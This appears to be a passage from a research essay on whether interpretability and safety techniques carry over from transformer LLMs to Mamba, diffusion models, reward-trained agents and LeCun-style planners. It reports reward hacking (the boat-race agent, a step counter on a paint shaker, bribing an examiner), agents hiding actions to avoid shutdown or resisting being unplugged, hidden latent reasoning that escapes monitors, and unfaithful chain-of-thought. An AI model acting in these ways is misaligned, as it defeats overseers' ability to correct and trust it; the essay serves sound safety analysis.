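Other tools can fail less visibly. Layer-wise relevance propagation estimates how much each input word contributed to an output by passing credit backward through the network. At every layer, the total credit should equal the output. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found that three components of Mamba break this rule.

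One of the three components is a gate that multiplies two signals, both of which depend on the input. If both signals equal x, the output is x², which is 9 when x is 3. The basic method multiplies the input by the rate at which the output changes, 2x, so it assigns 3 × 6 = 18 points of credit, twice the 9 it should distribute. The researchers corrected this by treating half of the product as a constant, and wrote new rules for the other two components.

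In tests on Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected method was far more accurate than the basic one. But the basic method didn't crash or produce obvious nonsense. On a negative movie review, for example, it sensibly gave credit to the word "disgusting". A developer who moved it to Mamba without checking the totals might have trusted its results.

### Tools for diffusion models

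Diffusion language models raise a different problem because they have familiar parts but fill in blanks over many passes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on blank or filled positions, and tried both. To steer a model, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream on each of 30 passes.

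The researchers scored steering by how much more strongly the intended concept appeared in the text, with a smaller adjustment for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream's best score was 0.38, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary LLM, scored −0.02. Qwen did slightly better in one of the middle layers. Diffusion models may be easier to steer because researchers can intervene again on each pass.

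Autoencoders are expensive to train, so it would help if developers could reuse them as a model changes. Those trained on Dream before it learned to follow instructions still worked well afterward, except in the deepest layer, where steering worked best.

### Refusal and preference training

Inspection tools are useful only if developers can also train a model to behave well. In refusal training, a model learns from examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA and Dream before and after training to follow instructions. The share of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests fell from 86% to 1.3% for LLaDA and from 66% to 1.9% for Dream, so diffusion models can learn to refuse.

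Diffusion models also share a weakness with ordinary LLMs. Refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an ordinary LLM's answer, and in a diffusion model it mainly affects the first few passes. Wang and colleagues found signs of refusal concentrated in the first 8% of passes, and *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of safety training fades quickly after that. Safeguards that assume a fixed writing order are therefore a poor fit for diffusion.

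Jeung and colleagues instead trained models to end their answer wherever harmful content appeared in it, at any point while generating it. In all three models they tried, this left far fewer unsafe answers than standard methods, averaged over several tests that included deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. The models lost little of their general ability.

Preference training takes more adaptation. A developer takes two answers to the same request and adjusts the model to make the one people preferred more probable relative to the other. With an ordinary LLM, developers can easily calculate an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. As *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains, they can't calculate it exactly for a diffusion model and have to rely on noisy estimates.

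Suppose the preferred answer's true score is two points higher than the other's, but each estimate has a typical error of three points. The estimated difference has a typical error of about 4.2 points, so the wrong answer scores higher about a third of the time. Averaging 16 estimates for each answer would cut this to about 3%, but would take 16 times as much computation. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) presents a method for reducing the noise, which made preference training practical for LLaDA. In tests by Jeung and colleagues on three diffusion models, the method led to fewer unsafe answers on average than refusal training alone.

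The best evidence on hybrids comes from commercial models such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, which companies released as assistants after much the same training stages as transformers. The methods evidently work well enough for everyday use, but it is harder to say whether the resulting behavior is as robust as in transformers. A fair test would give a hybrid and a matching transformer the same safety training and compare them. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are already a close match and would be a good place to start.

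### Reasoning in words

Developers also check LLMs by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model needs many steps to work out how to cheat on a task, part of the plan will probably appear in the text.

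In 2025 OpenAI used one LLM to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of cases when given the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when given only its actions. Written reasoning is incomplete, though. Anthropic found the same year that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach an answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

This kind of monitoring works only while models reason in words that people can read, and developers have an incentive to give up readable reasoning because a model's internal numbers can carry more information. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an internal list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,500 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. In 2024, researchers at Meta described Coconut, a model that feeds its internal numbers straight back in as the next input instead of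 turning them into a word. Another experimental model, from 2025, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes each token.

With designs like these, a monitor could still see the answer and any actions, but not the steps that led to them. Developers could try probes, sparse autoencoders or the tuned lens on the hidden steps, but all of these take more work than reading a sentence and give less certain results. The tuned lens, for instance, translates internal numbers into words the model might output next, and a hidden step may not correspond to any word.

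Hybrids should keep most of the benefit of written reasoning. Their recurrent layers carry information forward without words, but in Mamba each update is simple enough for a chip to calculate many of them in parallel, which leaves little room for long hidden chains of thought. Diffusion models are harder to judge. They produce readable text, but a model could fill in its answer first and then make up the reasoning above it, so a monitor would need to record the order in which the words appeared.

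### What is still untested

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers other designs largely by listing open questions. Researchers don't yet know in general how recurrent models store and update information, or how to trace a cause through a long series of updates. In diffusion models, they can't rely on the common shortcut of treating the next token (such as "yes" or "no" after a harmful request) as a sign of what the model is about to do.

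Mixture-of-experts layers complicate circuit analysis in both transformers and hybrids. When researchers change something in one layer, later layers may choose different small networks, or experts, so it is hard to tell which change affected the output. There are also too many possible combinations of experts to check each one. A layer that has 256 experts and uses eight for each token has about 410 trillion. Nemotron 3 has both expert layers and recurrent ones, so circuit analysis would face the problems of both.

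The models in these experiments were also small. The largest had about eight billion parameters, compared with 550 billion for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and much of the work on Mamba used a model with only 130 million. The experiments therefore don't directly show that the techniques would work on a leading hybrid or diffusion model. Inferring that they would is reasonable for steering and probes, which take little computing and need only the residual stream. The inference is weaker for circuit analysis, which Barez and colleagues say can require impractical amounts of computing on the largest models, even transformers. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to hide information from such tools, and experiments on small models can't rule that out.

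The table lists the main tests. The last row is an expectation rather than an experimental result.

| Technique | Designs and sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Mamba (2.8 billion), RWKV (7 billion) | Work, often with smaller effects than in transformers |
| Refusal direction taken from a transformer | Falcon-Mamba (7 billion), RWKV-6, Zamba2 hybrid (7 billion) | Works, but more weakly on RWKV-6 and in part of the hybrid |
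| Amplifying internal signals | Seven state-space models (130 million to 2.8 billion) | Higher benchmark scores on average; no test of honesty or refusal |
| Tuned lens | Mamba (790 million to 2.8 billion), RWKV (3 billion) | Works, less accurately on Mamba |
| Probes for knowledge | Mamba (2.8 billion) | About as accurate as on a transformer |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mamba (130 million) | Features match a transformer's nearly as well as two transformers' features match |
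| Sparse autoencoders | Dream (7 billion), LLaDA (8 billion), both diffusion | Work after changes to training and steering |
| Circuit analysis | Mamba (130 million) | Finds a similar procedure carried out by different parts |
| Relevance propagation | Mamba (130 million to 2.8 billion) | Unreliable until researchers wrote new rules for three components |
| Refusal training | Dream and LLaDA | Works on plain requests, but mainly affects the first passes |
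| Preference training | Dream and LLaDA | Works with less noisy probability estimates |
| Reading written reasoning | Hybrids, diffusion models, models that reason internally | Should work on hybrids; uncertain for diffusion; lost where reasoning is internal |

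## What would remain of today's alignment work if AGI were not an LLM?

State-space and diffusion models still learn from human text, so developers can train them to refuse harmful requests in much the same way as a transformer. A system less similar to an LLM might never learn to imitate people. Its developers would have to get its goals from another source, without the advantage LLM developers have of starting with a model that already imitates people.

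### What LLMs get from human text

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on aligning AI that learns as a brain does, asks why an AI system ever produces a skilled action instead of a random one. He gives an example that he acknowledges is made up. An untrained LLM might have a 10^−50 chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Pre-training on human text raises the chance to 0.1%, and later training raises it to 30%. Pre-training therefore makes success 10^47 times as likely, and later training makes it another 300 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for 95% of the improvement.

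Byrnes concludes that LLMs mostly do what a person would do in similar circumstances. Most people who write kindly aren't plotting against their readers, so a polite LLM probably isn't either. Preference training then favors some of these human patterns over others. LLMs also tend to interpret requests as people do, so someone who asks for help making more paper clips doesn't have to add that nobody should get hurt.

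An agent that learned only from reward could know a lot about people without behaving like them. Byrnes imagines one that sees a man stand in line and get an ice cream. It learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, but nothing makes it value waiting its turn. Whether it waits or pushes in depends on the reward function, the part of the program that scores what the agent does. Most people have social instincts that make fairness matter for its own sake. Nobody knows how to write those instincts as code. Byrnes explains his attempt to do so in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

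The 95% figure may already be too high for the hardest work that LLMs do. If nobody had ever found the proof, pre-training might raise the chance of writing it only to one in a trillion, and later training and search would have to supply the remaining 23% of the improvement. The more an LLM's abilities come from reward, the less we can predict about its behavior from its human origins.

### Agents that learn from reward

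In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human judgment limits what an agent can learn, because a rater who doesn't recognize a good strategy won't reward it. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. An agent that suggests cake recipes would be rewarded if somebody enjoyed the cake, whether or not an expert approved of the recipe. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practicing with proof-checking software.

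A single measure such as profit makes a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that combines many measurements into one reward, weighting each according to what the user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent looks for the behavior that maximizes this reward, while a second process adjusts the weights to make the user as satisfied as possible with that behavior. If the user complains of exhaustion, the second process might put less weight on steps and more on sleep.

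Silver and Sutton expect some safety benefits from agents that learn from experience. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change course, and developers could correct a bad reward function by trial and error before it did much harm. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow an AI system's attempts to improve itself. But Silver and Sutton admit that people would have fewer chances to step in when an agent pursued long-term goals by itself. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, which would make their reasoning harder to check.

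Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that agents would exploit any reward function of this kind. The fitness agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, and an agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward also included the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting it. Byrnes calls the range of possible reward functions a "snake pit". A better way of choosing w doesn't help if a capable agent would do something terrible under every setting of w.

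Even a perfect reward function might not be enough. The reward arrives only after the agent acts, so an agent that plans ahead has to rely on a learned estimate of how good each plan would be. Many people, for example, refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. If an agent's estimate is wrong, the actual reward usually corrects it afterward, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

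When an agent misbehaves today, its developers turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the shutdown and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Developers could limit the reward to what happens in the next hour, but then they would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

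Small-scale cheating of this kind is well documented. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to drive in circles and collect points while its boat was on fire, and never finished the race. There is much less evidence that a more capable agent would deceive or overpower people. Byrnes infers that it would from how reinforcement learning works, and nobody has built the kind of agent he describes. Some alignment researchers object that a reward doesn't have to become an agent's goal, because it strengthens whatever internal process led to the rewarded action, and that process could be well-meaning. But nobody has shown how to choose rewards that reliably produce a well-meaning agent. Silver said on a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

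### Planners with built-in goals

Yann LeCun wants researchers to give up most reinforcement learning as well as LLMs. His slides for an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, describe a machine that uses a world model to search for the actions that best meet its objective. It would learn from reward only when its predictions were wrong. Brown University (2026), where he gave the lecture, reports that he considers world models crucial to AI that can act safely.

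The model F predicts each new state of the world from the previous state and an action, so s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t)). The planner looks for the series of actions that minimizes the task cost of the final state plus the guardrail costs of all the states along the way. The task cost measures how far the machine is from finishing its job, and the guardrail costs penalize harm.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee across a room. The short route takes ten seconds but passes within half a meter of a child, while the long one takes 14. If the robot gets one penalty point for every second and 100 for coming that close to a person, the short route totals 110 points and the long one 14, so the robot takes the long one. For longer jobs, LeCun proposes planners at several levels, each with its own guardrails. On a trip from New York to Paris, one level would plan how to reach the airport and a lower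 one would plan how to find a taxi.

LeCun says such a system would be safe "by design not by fine-tuning", according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* His company, AMI Labs, lists "controllable and safe" among its aims. An LLM has only a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, and an unusual prompt can get around it. A planner would score every plan it considered against its guardrails. In principle, its developers could inspect a guardrail and change it without retraining the whole system.

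But a guardrail applies only to what the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that the child will move away, the short route gets a penalty of ten points and the robot takes it. Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to affect the robot's choice. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous but predicted to be safe, a planner that considers 100,000 plans will come across about ten of them. It will choose one if the predicted penalty is lower than for any plan that really is safe.

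Developers also have to decide what the guardrails should measure. In LeCun's original 2022 proposal, a permanent module calculates the machine's immediate "discomfort", including physical damage and the violation of hard-coded rules (Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*). LeCun also suggested something like hunger when the battery runs low, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy. In an earlier post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that a robot with a strong aversion to a low battery has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

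LeCun didn't explain how the module would recognize happiness, so Byrnes tried to fill in the details. People could label video clips for joy, praise and pain, and a neural network could learn to give the same scores. A robot might then score highly by keeping people on a morphine drip while they thanked it, or by making strange videos that fooled the network.

Fixed guardrails also conflict with a world model that keeps learning. LeCun wants the cost module to be unchangeable so that the machine can't drift into bad behavior. But as the model learns, it may change how it represents, say, a person in pain, and a fixed guardrail might no longer recognize one. If developers let the guardrail change along with the model, they lose some of the protection.

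For a factory robot, LeCun's approach could well be safer than refusal training, because sensors can measure force and distance. AGI would also need guardrails against lying and abusing power, and no sensors detect those. Developers could ask an LLM to judge whether a plan is deceptive. Safety would then depend again on a model trained on human text, and the planner might find deceptive plans that the LLM failed to flag. Byrnes thinks a safe version of LeCun's design may be possible, but that nobody yet knows what to put in the cost module.

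### Should researchers prepare for a different paradigm?

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on the kind of AI that already exists. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that needs no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and put the chance of people building it above 10%. Researchers could start immediately because they already knew roughly how to train such a system. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that early would probably be prosaic. Even a new kind of AGI would probably use many existing techniques.

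Christiano also calculated that knowing the right design in advance could speed up alignment work by at most a factor of one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If LLMs have a 70% chance of reaching AGI first, the limit is about 1.43. But this is an average, and a researcher who prepared for the wrong design could lose almost all the value of their work.

Christiano pictured prosaic AGI as a system that developers would train by reinforcement learning, not as an LLM. One of his worries was an automated company that pursued profit at everyone else's expense. Earlier that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, listed five research problems, including side effects and reward hacking, and used a cleaning robot as its main example.

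AI then shifted from reward-trained agents to LLMs, so we can see how much of that early work carried over. In 2017 Christiano and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. The same method later helped turn LLMs into chatbots. Reward hacking also reappeared in models that write code. Research on how a robot can explore safely has been much less useful for chatbots. This partial carryover is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the shift was in the easier direction, toward systems that understand what people say. A shift from LLMs to reward-trained agents would be in the harder direction.

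Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan and assumed that the current paradigm will continue. They argued that it has a large lead in money and skilled people, and that companies have little reason to invest in riskier approaches while it keeps improving. They thus treated crowding out as a reason to expect the paradigm to last. They also mentioned that the rising cost of the largest models makes a cheaper approach more attractive, which is a reason for doubt. Their plan becomes less useful but also less necessary if progress stalls, but they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" it if another paradigm takes over.

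Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm very broadly, however, as systems that use large amounts of computing and data for learning and search, such as AlphaGo. Silver's agents would therefore count, and LeCun's planners probably would too. The only examples they give of something outside the paradigm are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. Their assumption could prove correct even if most of the work specific to LLMs became useless.

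Shah and colleagues also postponed work on goal drift, in which a system's goals change because it learns so much while operating. They thought this unlikely in the near future, partly because AI was still poor at learning new skills during operation, and mentioned Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of that ability. LLMs have since learned to play ARC's newest games without any change to their parameters. This removes one of the reasons for postponing the work, though it doesn't show that LLMs' goals drift.

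Byrnes expects AGI to have more in common with MuZero than with an LLM. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, taught itself Go, chess and video games by learning a model of each game and planning with it. Byrnes doubts that one of DeepMind's main methods, using AI to help supervise more capable AI, would work on such a system. If an agent had spent six months building a company, a supervisor checking only one decision in a thousand would first have to learn most of what the agent had learned, so checking so few would save little work. There would also be no trustworthy agents of the new kind to act as supervisors.

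Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that preference training, interpretability and control (measures that assume an AI system may be hostile) could all transfer to a system like MuZero. He also expects developers of such a system to use an LLM as one of its components, so the change would be gradual. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes depends on this expectation, because an agent developed from an LLM could keep some human habits and concepts that an agent built from scratch would lack.

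### What would carry over

Techniques that depend on language, such as refusal training and reading a model's reasoning, are the least likely to remain useful. Some developers also train LLMs on written principles, which an agent that cannot process text could not use. LeCun's planner would reason in lists of numbers rather than words, although its developers might add an LLM to take instructions.

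Techniques that depend on neural networks have better prospects, because Silver's agents and LeCun's planners would both contain them. Experiments on close alternatives to LLMs suggest that probes and steering can transfer to a new design more easily than findings about particular circuits. Probes might become more important, because a guardrail against hurting people has to detect people in the world model's internal numbers, which is the kind of detection probes do. None of these techniques would work on a system with no neural network, such as AlexNot, but people can read AlexNot's programs directly.

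Other safety measures don't depend on how an AI system works internally. They include protection against theft, limits on what a system can access, incident reporting, law, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network.

| Work depends on | Examples | Agent trained by reward | Planner with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language | Reading written reasoning, refusal training, written principles | Mostly lost if the agent starts from nothing | Mostly lost, except in any LLM that takes instructions |
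| Neural networks | Probes, steering, preference training | Should work after adaptation, with repeated checks as the agent learns | Should work after adaptation, and may help to build guardrails |
| Neither | Capability tests, access limits, incident reporting, law | Carries over, but test results go out of date | Carries over, but tests need physical tasks |

Even these measures would need changes. Many capability tests consist of written questions, which a robot's planner couldn't answer. A system that never stops learning can also acquire a dangerous skill after it passes a test. If its developer tested it every three months, the latest results would be about six weeks old on average. Incident reports would also be harder to use. All copies of an LLM have the same parameters, so a failure in one is evidence about every copy, but copies of an agent that learned from different users would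 gradually become different systems.

Some laws also assume that dangerous AI requires a lot of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sutton's lab wants to build an agent that learns on about 20 watts. At the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, such an agent would need about 11,000 years to reach that threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but someone would first have to notice that the agent was dangerous.

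### A rough calculation

Let p be the probability that a different paradigm reaches AGI first, and t the fraction of today's alignment work that would transfer to it. The expected useful share of the work is then (1 − p) + pt. If p is 0.3 and t is 0.4, the share is 0.82. If only a tenth of the work transfers, it is still 0.73. Both inputs are guesses, and recent progress in LLMs is a reason to choose a lower p.

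An average of 0.82 can be falsely reassuring because it combines a 70% chance that all the work is useful with a 30% chance that only 40% of it is. If safety required at least half of the work to be usable, there would be a 30% chance of falling short. The shortfall could also come in the more dangerous case, since a new kind of AI might be harder to align than an LLM.

The formula also assumes that all of today's work will be useful if LLMs reach AGI first. Byrnes disputes this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that imitation can't take LLMs far beyond what people already know, so developers would have to make them pursue results by any effective means, which would remove what makes them relatively safe today. One reader replied that an LLM might keep humanlike goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning, because it started by imitating people. If 20%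 of today's work were useless for an LLM-based AGI, the total would fall from 0.82 to 0.68.

A technique that takes three years to adapt is also no help if developers have only one. A monitoring tool that transfers poorly can do harm if it seems to work on the new system but gives wrong results. On the other hand, Shah and colleagues hope that each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. If LLMs could help to align a system from a different paradigm, t would understate the value of work on LLMs.

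The formula also doesn't determine how many researchers should prepare for alternatives. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of AGI safety and alignment researchers focus on LLMs, though he doesn't explain how he got that figure. Suppose that the value of preparation rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that work transfers equally well in both directions between LLMs and alternatives. If p is 0.3 and nothing transfers, about 16% of researchers should work on alternatives. If 40% transfers, none should. Moving even the first few is worthwhile only if less than about 18% transfers. This treats all alternatives as one, which makes preparing for them look easier than it is. Still, Byrnes and Greenblatt's disagreement about transfer matters at least as much as the odds of a new paradigm.

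### Would fewer rivals be safer?

Crowding out could help safety by making it more likely that AGI will resemble systems people have already studied. Developers have years of experience with how LLMs fail, and they can read at least part of the models' reasoning. If investors had divided their money among ten paradigms, alignment researchers would have had to divide their time too, and most would have worked on paradigms that didn't lead to AGI.

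But even if LLMs crowd out other approaches, AGI could still come unexpectedly from a different approach, and fewer people would be prepared for it. Specialists are slow to change fields, and they might have little time to adapt to a new paradigm. LLMs could help invent it, perhaps at a company whose safety staff had worked only on LLMs. Alignment researchers would also have had few working examples of the new paradigm to practice on. Byrnes thinks they can learn a good deal from the human brain, but Christiano's argument for studying existing AI implies that real systems are a better guide.

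A wider range of approaches might also include safer ones. People can check the programs that AlexNot finds, and LeCun's guardrails would at least be explicit. If such designs never get enough money for a serious test, developers can't choose them, even if they would be easier to control.

Even so, investing in an alternative doesn't always improve safety. If more money raised the chance of a different paradigm from 30% to 50%, the useful share of today's work would fall from 0.82 to 0.70. The money would improve safety only if the new paradigm were safer by enough to make up for that loss. Ineffable's billion dollars may make AI research more varied and still leave the world less prepared.

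Safety researchers can study alternatives to LLMs without helping anyone build them on a large scale. They can test reward functions on small agents and guardrails on simple planners, which takes far less computing than training a leading model. If 40% of today's work transfers, research that helps only with alternatives may not be worth the effort. But LLM developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, so research on how to specify rewards should help whether a powerful reward-driven agent comes from Silver's lab or is developed from an LLM.
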